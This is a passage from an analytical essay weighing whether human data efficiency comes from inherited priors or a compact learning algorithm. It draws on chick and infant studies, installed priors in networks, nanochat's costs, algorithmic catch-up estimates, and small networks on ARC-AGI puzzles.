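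To check that the disguised versions weren't just harder to look at, the team ran the program on similar versions of the small game. It did equally well without recognisable objects or usable-looking surfaces. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its network applies the same filters to every part of the image and so has a preference for visual similarity built in. The program was also rewarded for reaching situations it predicted badly, a form of curiosity that is itself a prior but took very little code. A standard learning method without that reward had not come close to finishing after 10 million steps.

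Priors can also mislead. The team made another small game with a princess in plain view and rewards hidden in the empty space around her. All 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

These experiments can't distinguish what people inherit from what they learn in childhood, though some knowledge, such as knowledge about keys, must be learned. Dubey and colleagues note that infants have some notion of an object by two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. This order roughly matches their ranking of the cues. We would expect that if the most useful priors were innate, but a good general learner would also pick up the most general regularities first.

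### Chicks and networks that see the same things

An experimenter can control everything a newborn animal has ever seen. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University hatches chicks in darkness and raises each one alone in a box with screens on two walls. In one experiment, chicks spent their first week with a single virtual object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first object they see and try to stay near it, so Wood could test whether they recognised it by recording where they stood. In the second week, he showed the object on one screen, turning through one of eleven new ranges of angles, and an unfamiliar object on the other. The chicks recognised their object in all eleven ranges.

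For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) built a copy of the box in a video game engine and recorded 80,000 images from a virtual chick moving around inside it. They trained transformers on these images, starting from random weights and with no built-in assumptions about space or objects. The networks were trained only to give similar internal descriptions to images seen within 300 milliseconds of each other. They recognised the object from new angles about as well as the chicks did.

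Unlike the chicks, the networks had help from labelled images, which the team used to train a simple classifier that turned the networks' internal descriptions into answers. In the main test, the labelled images came from eleven of the twelve ranges of view, but the networks still roughly matched the chicks with labels from only one. The amount of data is harder to compare. Pandey and colleagues suppose that a visual system learns from about ten images a second, which would be 430,000 on the first day if a chick sleeps half the time, or 3 million in a week. The networks had far fewer distinct images but went through them 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations. Whether we count distinct images or presentations, the networks did not need enormously more data than the chicks.

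*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found similar abilities in convolutional networks, which do have spatial assumptions built in. The networks that learned from the order in which images appeared also tended to succeed and fail at the same angles as the chicks.

The costly-prior account credits human efficiency to evolution's long search. Chicks are products of the same search, yet a blank network with a generic learning method kept up with them. This is a problem for the costly-prior account, at least where vision is concerned, and no less of a problem for the compact-algorithm account, because the network's learning method was ordinary. The likelihood ratio between the two accounts is therefore not far from 1. The result does shrink the gap that either account has to explain, at least for one basic skill.

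Children provide a more demanding test of the same kind. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children, about three months of waking life. The network receives one frame and a tenth of the next, and predicts the rest of that second frame. Since the first frame shows what everything looks like, the network can use the few visible patches of the second to infer how things moved. After training, the team could use the network for other tasks by altering its input. For example, to find the outline of a cup, they shift one small patch of the cup and check which other pixels the network predicts will move with it.

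The network came close to systems trained on large labelled datasets at tracking motion, judging depth and separating objects. It also got nearly everything right on a short test of what happens when a hand pushes or lifts things. A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks. But another recent design, V-JEPA2, which did well on the physical test after its usual training, did poorly when the team trained it on the same children's video. The choice of what to predict made a large difference to data efficiency. That choice is a kind of prior, but a short one, and a university group found it without a frontier developer's budget. The team also designed by hand the alterations that extract each ability, and compared the network with other machines rather than with children.

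Chicks do have some knowledge that such training doesn't explain. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised chicks with a moving object that nothing ever hid. When screens first appeared and the object went behind one, the chicks waited at the correct screen. In a second experiment, four chicks saw thousands of impossible events, in which an object went behind one screen and came out from behind the other, and no normal ones. They still went to the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised in a normal world.

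This is the clearest case here of an inherited prior, because the chicks expected objects to persist without ever having seen one hidden, and kept that expectation despite a great deal of contrary evidence. The groups were small, but all eight chicks in the second experiment behaved the same way. Yet the prior may have a simple origin. Before birth, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina. Each wave is a bounded patch that moves along a continuous path, as an object does. Wood and colleagues suggest that a simple rule, strengthening connections between cells that fire in close succession, could turn this activity into an expectation of lasting objects, and that the brain then stops revising it. If they are right, the chick gets its prior by training on synthetic data inside the egg. The genes would only have to specify the waves, the learning rule and the time to stop, though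 evolution may still have taken very long to find that combination.

### People who learn without sight or hearing

Blindness and deafness remove sensory data, along with any priors a child would have learned by seeing or hearing, but leave inherited priors in place. Byrnes, commenting on a LessWrong essay about the data-efficiency gap, estimates that vision makes up more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%. If about 4 × 10^15 bits pass through a sighted person's optic nerves by the age of 18, someone born blind receives perhaps 4 × 10^13 bits from all the other senses, less than a tenth of the data in a corpus of 30 trillion tokens. Blind people nevertheless learn law, mathematics and programming.

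People blind from birth can still learn fast, which counts against abundant sensory data as the main source of human intelligence. It also limits what we can conclude from the video games, because much of what Dubey's players lost was knowledge about how things look, which people blind from birth never had. But this evidence does little to tell a general algorithm from inherited priors. A general algorithm could work on touch and sound as readily as on sight, and an inherited expectation of solid objects or other minds needn't depend on the eyes either.

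People who are both deaf and blind would be the most striking case. Byrnes says they are basically as competent as other people except where the missing senses are directly relevant, but he cites no study, and good evidence is hard to find. Helen Keller, the best-known example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Some causes of deafblindness from birth, such as rubella during pregnancy, can also damage the brain. So the argument is strong for blindness but much weaker for deafblindness from birth.

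### Giving priors to machines

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis et al., 2021) roughly reverses what Dubey's team did. It describes a game-playing program that was given some of the assumptions people bring to a new game: the world contains objects, these follow simple physical rules, and some of them are agents with goals. The program had to work out each game's rules itself, and it planned its moves by simulating their results. On 90 games in the style of old Atari titles, it learned almost as fast as people, within minutes of play.

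The program had a lot of help. It received objects and their positions rather than raw pixels, and it framed its guesses about the rules in much the same small language that the games were written in, so it never had to search far for the correct ones. Byrnes also objected that the program isn't a deep neural network, so its success doesn't explain why deep networks need so much data. Another commenter replied that the program is informative precisely because it isn't one. Known algorithms match people once they have good priors, and people do much worse without theirs, so perhaps the human learning algorithm is nothing special. For video games, that seems the best reading of the two experiments together. It is a serious problem for the compact-algorithm account, though only in this one narrow domain.

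McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, started with a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For example, one rule allows AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Rules are built from a small set of operations, such as joining and repeating, and the prior gives higher probability to rules that need fewer operations.

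To transfer this preference to a neural network, they used meta-learning, which trains a network to learn new tasks more effectively. In each round, they briefly trained a copy of the network on one language drawn from the prior, then tested it on new strings from that language. They used the copy's errors to adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better from the same brief training. They then tested the network on 56 new languages. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as a symbolic program that uses such a prior directly, while the network with the transferred prior came close to the symbolic program.

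The gain on English was tiny. On a corpus of 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, the transferred prior lowered perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, from 19.75 to 19.67. With half of the corpus, perplexity fell from 23.4 to 22.7. Since halving the corpus raised the ordinary network's perplexity from 19.75 to 23.4, the prior was worth about 2% more text on the full corpus and about 13% more on half of it. It helped most in a small network trained on a thirty-second of the text, where perplexity fell from 57.4 to 51.2. It also made the networks better at sentences with several nested phrases, as a prior about repetition should.

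Even the tenfold saving on formal languages may be partly an artefact of the scoring. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score covered only the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which the network usually sees in training. Well and colleagues tested one of the networks on strings of As followed by an equal number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with up to 16 of each letter, it could tell where a string should end for up to 38 of each but failed at every greater length, whereas a learner that had found the rule would never fail. The network also got worse at predicting new strings when trained for longer than McCoy and Griffiths had allowed. Well and colleagues conclude that meta-learning gave the network a favourable starting point but no real Bayesian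 prior. Favourable starting weights still count as a prior in the broad sense, because the learner brings them to the task, but these got the network only part of the way to the rule.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, installed a prior unrelated to language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell changes according to the states of its neighbours. The team used 12-by-12 grids with ten possible states per cell, and a small neural network with random weights set the rule for each grid. To remove overly predictable sequences, they discarded any that a standard file-compression program could shrink to less than half its size. They then trained a language model to predict how the grids would develop. Each sequence followed a different rule, so the model could predict well only by inferring the rule from the earlier part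 of the sequence.

After 164 million tokens of this, the team trained the model on ordinary text, code or mathematics. In the main comparisons, its final perplexity was 4–6% lower than that of a model trained from scratch, and it reached that model's final perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. An equivalent warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of real text, ten times as much data, helped less. Most of the benefit of the first warm-up was in the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that relate each token to earlier ones. It had produced many more of the components that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came next. On school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%.

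The benefit grew as the team increased model size from 1.6 billion to 3 billion parameters, training on up to 98 billion tokens of text. The experiment does not show whether the benefit would persist at the trillions of tokens that frontier developers use.

### What the priors cost

All of these priors took little computing or human effort to create by the standards of AI development. Lee's team drew its rules at random, and the automaton data made up less than 0.2% of the tokens in its largest run. Well and colleagues report that McCoy and Griffiths's network went through 25,000 short rounds of practice, which takes little computing for a two-layer network. Tsividis's team had to put in more thought, but it could draw on its members' own understanding of objects and goals, and on decades of research with infants. People can write down some of the priors they have, which is much easier than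 finding them by blind search.

The priors that closed most of a gap were narrow, and the broad ones closed little, so the video-game result does not show that useful priors are generally easy to build. A factor of 1.6 is very small compared with the 150,000-fold gap in text. Closing that gap would take about 25 more improvements of the same size, assuming each kept its full effect when combined with the others, which is unlikely. A developer might therefore find each prior easy to build but the full set hard, especially if every domain needs its own, and that would fit the costly-prior account fairly well. The compact-algorithm account also predicts small gains from installed priors, so the results for language favour neither side by much.

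### Skills too recent for evolution

Byrnes's point about rockets also applies to calculus and Python. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, cited such recent skills as evidence for a better learning algorithm in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* of November 2025. He grants that inherited priors may explain much of human vision, hearing and movement. He recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his time at home and seen little variety. But he says that language, mathematics and programming are recent, and that if people learn these well too, the reason is "probably not so much a complicated prior" but something more fundamental about how they learn.

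Sutskever accepts that models outperform the average person at mathematics and coding, but his claim is about learning. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who does nearly as well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first.

Old priors can help with new skills. Video games are about as recent as programming, yet Dubey's players relied on the same expectations about objects that infants have at two months. Mathematics may similarly draw on a sense of space and quantity, and programming on language, planning and an understanding of cause and effect. People have also shaped these subjects to suit themselves. A notation or programming language that most learners found impossible would not have lasted, so those that survive were partly selected for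 being easy to learn with human priors.

Sutskever gives emotions as an example of such a prior. He describes a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions tell people whether things are going well long before they know the final result. Evolution hard-coded emotions, mostly in our mammal ancestors, and he thinks they are useful in the modern world because they are simple. A student who feels uneasy halfway through a proof benefits from this evolved signal.

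The argument from recent skills therefore counts against a long list of specialised priors, but much less against a few very general ones. A prior that helps with everything from handling socks to doing calculus is hard to tell apart from part of a learning algorithm. Forecasts then depend mainly on how hard it is to find. Sutskever believes that such a principle exists and can be found, but he would not describe it publicly. He also said that neurons may do more computation than we think, which could be an obstacle.

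### How much data a trained model needs for one more skill

Patel objected to the costly-prior account because models have poor marginal data efficiency even after pretraining has given them their priors. He writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that an educated person, unlike a model, doesn't need "100 different professors" to learn another programming language.

But developers' spending on data doesn't measure how much data their models need. Patel points out in the same essay that a company can spread the cost of teaching a skill over billions of sessions, so it can be "ludicrously inefficient" and still make money. A developer who can buy 10,000 worked examples has little reason to find out whether 50 would be enough. Developers also want a product that works reliably for millions of customers, a higher standard than we apply to someone who has just learned a language. Patel's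 figures are best read as an upper limit on what a trained model needs.

In-context learning suggests that the true figure is sometimes very low. The essay that Byrnes was answering observes that a frontier model can often pick up a new notation from one example, use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its documentation once, and follow a project's conventions within a session. It compares this to a child who hears the word "zebra" and already has a place for it, because most of the learning happened earlier. Lee's experiment supports part of this explanation. Practice at inferring random rules made models better at finding patterns in context, so at least some of this ability comes from a prior that takes little training to install.

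But a model loses what it learns this way when the session ends, unless someone supplies the same text again. A documented library is also an easy case, since it resembles thousands of others in the training data. A fairer test would use a skill that is new to both people and models. Researchers could invent a programming language with unusual rules, teach it to experienced programmers and a trained model with the same lessons and exercises, and let the model update its weights. Patel's argument would be very hard to answer if the model needed hundreds of times as many exercises as the programmers to write the language well a week later without notes. If it needed about as many as they did, most of the gap would come from what people know before they begin.

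Byrnes uses driving to argue that we are missing a learning algorithm, and he counts the learner's whole life as data. He says no generic learning algorithm we know of would drive as well as a person after the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, followed by 30 hours of driving lessons. If one could, he argues, companies would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

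The essay's author replied that the problem may be size. He gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that plans using a learned model of a game, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. It would need more than a thousand times as much memory as the computer in a current Tesla, so a car company would have little reason to build it. A research laboratory could still run it in a data centre and test it on simulated roads. If it drove well, the human advantage at driving would come more from size and extra computation than from an undiscovered algorithm or anything evolution built in.

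## Small laboratories matching the frontier

Suppose a university group with a few dozen chips trained a language model from scratch on a billion tokens and matched a frontier model trained on 30 trillion. This should not much surprise anyone who holds the compact-algorithm account. If the missing idea is short and cheap to test, most of the people who could find it work outside the few richest companies. On the costly-prior account, the result would be very surprising, because the group would have had to find, on a small budget, assumptions that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce and that much richer developers have failed to reproduce. Believers in costly priors would suspect that the group had copied those assumptions from someone else, and with present methods that suspicion would usually be correct.

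A smaller improvement would be much weaker evidence. Frontier developers have had little reason to make models learn from less text, so a small team that beats them at this may only be the first to try. A twofold gain like the one Kim's team estimated, or even a fivefold one, is compatible with both accounts. A thousandfold gain would be much harder to explain under the costly-prior account, provided the small laboratory achieved it alone.

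### Where a small laboratory's efficiency can come from

When a small laboratory matches the frontier with little data, its model has often been distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. A student model trained on a billion tokens of a larger teacher's worked answers can look extremely data-efficient, because those answers leave out useless material and spell out the hard steps. But the teacher was first trained on trillions of tokens, and there is no saving in data once those are counted.

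Patel thinks most followers keep up by training on the answers of stronger models. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that the lag is so short because most progress comes from data. Anyone can collect a model's answers through its public interface, which doesn't reveal its training settings or small design changes. His inference is a little hasty, since training tricks also spread through papers and through people who change jobs. Either way, much of the followers' progress must come from something that spreads easily, so their cheap success is weak evidence about how hard that thing was to find.

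A developer can also have a larger model grade web pages, then train the small model only on those rated highly. The small model still starts from random parameters and is trained only on human writing, but part of its efficiency comes from the larger model's selection of pages. Children get similar help from parents and teachers, so banning all selection would hold machines to a stricter standard than people.

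Falling hardware prices cause confusion whenever a team reports its efficiency in dollars. Tuning to one benchmark also causes confusion. A team may settle hundreds of design choices by checking which option scores better on a particular test. Each choice is then a small prior about that test and may not help on any other. Large developers do this too, so the frontier score can be as inflated as the small laboratory's.

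### GPT-2 for $73

Nanochat, Karpathy's small open-source project, shows the combined result of several of these effects. It trains a language model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on CORE, a collection of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy puts the cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000, for 32 Google chips running for a week at $8 an hour each. Training the nanochat model takes three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and costs $73, about 600 times less.

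Byrnes gives a rough breakdown of that factor in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The shares in the last column are on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Software optimised for the particular chips | 2.5 | 14% |
| All together | 600 | 100% |

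The hardware figure is the best supported. Epoch AI estimates that the computation a dollar buys has grown by 30% a year, which compounds to about sixfold over seven years. The other figures are guesses. Byrnes wrote the post quickly, says he is "not remotely an expert" on the subject, and offers the breakdown only to show that a 600-fold saving is compatible with modest progress in algorithms.

If he is roughly right, better learning algorithms account for only a quarter of the saving, or about 26% a year. That figure measures computation, and a model that needs a fifth of the computation may still need more than a fifth of the text.

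The factor for data also depends on a larger model. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas Nanochat learns from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages. Llama 3, a model with 70 billion parameters, rated sample pages for educational value, and a filter trained on those ratings selected the pages for the collection. Such pages also suit a test of reasoning and knowledge particularly well, and the choice of pages would probably matter less for plain text prediction.

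A $73 training run matched GPT-2, but most of the saving came from sources other than a better learning algorithm, and much of it came from industries and models that cost billions of dollars to build. Someone shown this result in 2019 could reasonably have concluded that a lone programmer had found a far better algorithm.

### How fast followers catch up

Nanochat arrived seven years after GPT-2. Developers closer to the frontier catch up faster, and several researchers have tried to measure how quickly the computation needed for a given level of ability falls once somebody has reached it. The standard estimate, by Ho and colleagues (2024), is that it fell about threefold a year for pretraining from 2012 to 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually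 be 60× per Year* (2025), based on models from 2023 to 2025 scored on an average of ten benchmarks.

For each level of ability, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached it with less training computation than any before them. The weighted average of the slopes is a fall in required computation of about 60-fold a year, or a halving every two months. The median is 16-fold a year. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

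One critic objected that a reliable method would not give such scattered results. Estimates for separate levels of ability ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some trend lines were fitted to only two models. The critic also suspected that Meta and xAI had used so much computation to train Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 that later models looked efficient by comparison. Removing both lowered the average from about 60-fold to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold. Other biases are harder to remove. Newer models may have seen more of the benchmark questions. Many also reason at length before answering, which shifts computation from training to use, and the analysis counts only training. Yet the critic's own forecast for the successors to one DeepSeek model worked out at about 13-fold in a year, so the disagreement was more about the method than about how fast progress would be.

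The analysis counts only the follower's own training run. If the follower learned from a larger model's answers (distillation), the total omits the larger model's computation. We should therefore see rapid catch-up if priors take a great deal of computation to find but very little to copy, and also if algorithms are improving fast. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason for a related trend, the roughly threefold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of given quality. Without a way to separate the two causes, the 60-fold figure, even if correct, would barely shift the odds between the compact-algorithm and costly-prior accounts. It would mean that the first developer to build a data-efficient system can't expect to be the only one with such a system for long.

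### Small networks on grid puzzles

The best candidate examples of a small laboratory beating the frontier without such help come from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows two to four pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. A rule might reflect the pattern or make the coloured blocks fall. People find most puzzles fairly easy. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, combines several rules in one puzzle.

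Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that a network of 27 million parameters, trained without any text, solved about 40% of the original puzzles. DeepSeek's R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, solved 15.8%. The smaller network was loosely modelled on the brain, with a slow part to plan and a fast part to fill in details. The result spread widely because it looked like a brain-inspired algorithm beating far larger models with almost no data.

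ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, then tested which parts of the system accounted for its performance. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the system scored 32% on puzzles kept off the internet and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. When the team replaced the two-part network with an untuned ordinary transformer of the same size, the score fell by only about five percentage points. Feeding the network's answer back in for revision made a much bigger difference. One round of revision during training added 13 points, and eight passes in all doubled the score.

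The network also learned differently from a person, who can look at a puzzle's examples and try the rule on the new grid. It receives only the new grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, so it has to learn from the examples beforehand, by training on up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle with the colours swapped or the grid rotated. This is fair, because the answer it has to predict stays hidden, but the network can't attempt a puzzle without first training on its examples. Most of what it learns is specific to one puzzle. When ARC Prize left out 560 other puzzles and trained it only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, it still reached 31%, compared with 41% for the full set. The altered copies are also a prior, because the researcher who made them already knew that swapping colours leaves the rule intact.

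In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's Montreal laboratory dropped the brain analogy. The paper's Tiny Recursive Model has one network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer and a set of working notes, revises the notes several times, uses them to update the answer, and repeats this process up to 16 times. It beat the larger network on both versions of the benchmark. Training took about three days on four H100 chips, which would cost roughly $900 at the hourly rate Karpathy paid for nanochat.

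Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, matched the Tiny Recursive Model with even less computation, by training a small transformer for an hour and a half on a single gaming card. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters and starts afresh on every puzzle, with no other data, looking for the shortest description that accounts for the examples. It probably comes as close as any of these systems to the spirit of the compact-algorithm account, since it relies on a single general principle and ordinary hardware. But it solves only 20% of the original puzzles, at about 20 minutes each on a gaming card, according to ARC Prize (2025).

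| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Vakde's transformer | small | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, single network | 18 million | 54.5% | 8.3% |
| Hu and colleagues, combined networks | 73 million | 60.4% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, pretrained on text | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
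| Average person | | 60.2% | |

### What the vision networks add

Priors account for much of the success of the highest-scoring networks trained only on these puzzles. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) treated each grid as a picture and used a standard image-processing transformer. Without any visual assumptions, it solved 26.8% of the puzzles. Encoding positions in two dimensions raised this to 43%. The team then placed each grid at random positions and sizes on a larger canvas, so that the network would learn that a shape stays the same when it moves or grows. This raised the score to 54.5%, and combining several networks matched the average person's score.

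These assumptions doubled the score and took little effort to write down, much like the priors for the video games. But the size of each contribution depends on the order of the experiments. Adding two-dimensional positions raised the score by 16 points when the network had no other visual help, but removing them from the finished system lowered it by only 3.5, presumably because the other assumptions supply much of the same information.

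Hu and colleagues supplemented the 400 training puzzles with about 400,000 extra pairs, 1,000 for each puzzle, from a collection that another researcher had generated with programs. Without this earlier training, the network scored 26.4% by learning each test puzzle from scratch. The final answer also depended on a vote across the network's answers to 510 versions of the test grid, while a person who solves the puzzle needs only one. On a single version, with a single attempt, the trained network was right only 35.9% of the time.

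More computation per example therefore explains part of these results, as do priors that are easy to build in. Larger networks also help, up to a point. The vision network solved 44.4% of the puzzles with 6 million parameters, 54.5% with 18 million and 53% with 66 million. The Tiny Recursive Model also did worse with more layers, since a bigger network could memorise its small training set.

### Do the small networks work on anything else?

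There is little sign so far that one tiny network can handle many different tasks. Jolicoeur-Martineau also trained tiny networks on mazes and very hard Sudoku puzzles. After training on only 1,000 Sudokus, the best design solved 87.4% of 423,000 new ones, but the same design, trained on mazes, solved none. Another version solved 85.3% of the mazes but only 74.7% of the Sudokus. Each kind of puzzle needed its own training run and, for the best results, its own design. The networks also give one fixed answer to each question, so they can't write a paragraph or hold a conversation, where many answers would do.

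Later work on this family of networks has largely used the same puzzles. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (September 2026) and *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (October 2026) both examine Sudoku, mazes and ARC. These puzzles have conveniences that learning to drive or practise law lacks. They have small grids, exact rules and answers that a computer can check, and Vakde adds that every concept in the ARC test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles.

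Even on ARC, pretrained models have overtaken the tiny networks. The winning entry in the 2025 contest used synthetic data and parts of the Tiny Recursive Model, and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams passed 85% and the best reached 91.25%.

One of the leading entries of 2026 could easily pass for a result that the compact-algorithm account predicts, because a small entrant appeared to have beaten one of the richest laboratories in the world at learning new games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 in twelve hours on four modest chips. Using a single chip, it scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of games whose rules the player must discover. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on a different selection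 of those games, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

But the system runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters that others had already trained. Frieder compressed it to fit the hardware, used distillation to recover some of what compression had lost, and improved it with further training. He attributes the score to many such choices rather than to any single component. The small budget covers only the last stage of a long process, so the entry is good evidence that reusing a prior costs little once it has been learned.

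In late 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number for each ARC colour in its reasoning, although nobody had told it that the task was from ARC or which numbers stood for which colours. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. A large model's success on these puzzles is therefore not a clean measure of how well it learns something new, and a small laboratory's system may score lower because the large model remembers material from its training.

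### Companies that pursue data efficiency

Several new companies hope to find a better way for machines to learn. The clearest example is Flapping Airplanes, which three founders started in San Francisco in late 2025. It aims to build models that learn without massive datasets, according to Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026), a notice about one of its founders. It first raised $180 million. In October 2026 it raised another $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, according to Stanciuc's *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026).

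The laboratory has no product on sale and seems to have published no paper on data efficiency. The most concrete work its founders have described is their own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Asher Spector says that getting 10% more performance out of each chip would be enormously valuable. He may well be right, but this would save computation without changing how much a model learns from each example.

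Stanciuc names other labs that put research before products. LeCun's AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026, and Mirendil raised $200 million in June. Flourish, which was reportedly seeking about $500 million in May, is inspired by the brain but aims to use less energy, which is a different goal from learning from less data. These sums show that investors think a better learning method is possible, but they aren't evidence that one exists.

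A laboratory's resources affect how we should interpret its success. A company with a billion dollars can test many ideas at considerable scale, so if it found a very data-efficient algorithm, we would learn little about whether a short algorithm like that is hard or easy to find. The same discovery by four graduate students would be much stronger evidence for the compact-algorithm account. The lack of an announced breakthrough so far is only weak evidence against that account, because these companies are young and might not publish one.

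### What a convincing result would need

A small laboratory's announcement should move opinion a long way only if it meets conditions that rule out the cheaper explanations.

| Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The network starts from random parameters | Priors inherited from an earlier model |
| No large model wrote, rated or selected the training data | Distillation, whether open or hidden |
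| One design learns many unrelated kinds of task, with the same settings | Tuning to one benchmark |
| The saving in data grows as the amount of data grows | A head start that fades |
| Another group gets the same result, on tests written afterwards | Mistakes, leaked answers and luck |

The condition about growth needs some explanation. In the Chinchilla formula, limited data adds B/D^β to the error. A method that lowers B saves the same proportion of data at every scale. A method that raises β saves more and more. If an old and a new method do equally well at D₀ tokens, and the new one has the higher exponent β′, then to match the old method at D tokens the new one needs only

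$$D' = D_0\left(\frac{D}{D_0}\right)^{\beta/\beta'}$$

If the two methods perform equally well at 10 million tokens and the new one doubles the exponent, it would need about 17 billion tokens to match an old model trained on 30 trillion. That is far less data, but still about 85 times the 200 million tokens a person takes in by adulthood. Matching the old model with only 200 million tokens would require an exponent about five times the old one.

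A small group can look for a steeper slope without training anything large. It could train both methods on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million tokens and see whether the gap between them widens. The line might bend later, as many do, so a widening gap would only be a reason to take the method seriously and pay for bigger runs. A steeper slope would also be evidence for a better learning rule rather than the kinds of prior that researchers have installed so far. McCoy and Griffiths's prior, for example, helped less the more English the network had read, as a head start would. A prior that captured something deep about language might steepen the slope too, so the distinction isn't perfect.

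None of the projects so far comes close to meeting every condition. Nanochat starts from random parameters and answers a fair range of questions, but a large model helped to select its training data. The tiny ARC networks don't rely on large models, but they handle too narrow a range of tasks. Frieder's entry starts from a network that someone else pretrained. None of these projects has shown that its data advantage grows with scale.

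Even if a result met all five, we would need two more facts to know which account it supported. We would need the size of the network and the computation it used on each example, since a group with donated chips might have trained something very large. We would also need to know how much searching came before the success. It is hard to tell from a single success whether the idea was easy to find or someone got lucky after thousands of researchers had tried and given up. If several unconnected groups reached similar methods within a year or two, the idea was probably easy to find.

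## Finding a simple learning rule in the cortex

A learning rule found in the brain would be more direct evidence than a small laboratory's success, because nobody could suspect that it came from a larger model. The rule would still have to do something that existing training methods can't. Neuroscientists already have several candidates, but most compute nearly the same corrections as the method used to train language models.

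### Credit assignment

The credit assignment problem is working out which synapses to change after an error, and whether to strengthen or weaken each one. When a tennis player hits the ball into the net, for example, most of the synapses in the player's brain have nothing to do with the mistake. Of those that do, some should get stronger and others weaker.

Artificial networks solve it by backpropagation. The network turns its input into an output one layer at a time, and the training program measures the error L at the end. It then works backwards with the chain rule of calculus. For a network with four layers,

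$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_4}\cdot\frac{\partial x_4}{\partial x_3}\cdot\frac{\partial x_3}{\partial x_2}\cdot\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial w_1}$$

Here x₂, x₃ and x₄ are the activities of the later layers, and w₁ stands for the connections between the first layer and the second. The left side is how much the error would change if those connections became slightly stronger. Each factor on the right is how much one step affects the next. Since the layers share most of these factors, a single backward sweep produces a separate correction for every connection, with only about twice the computation of the forward pass.

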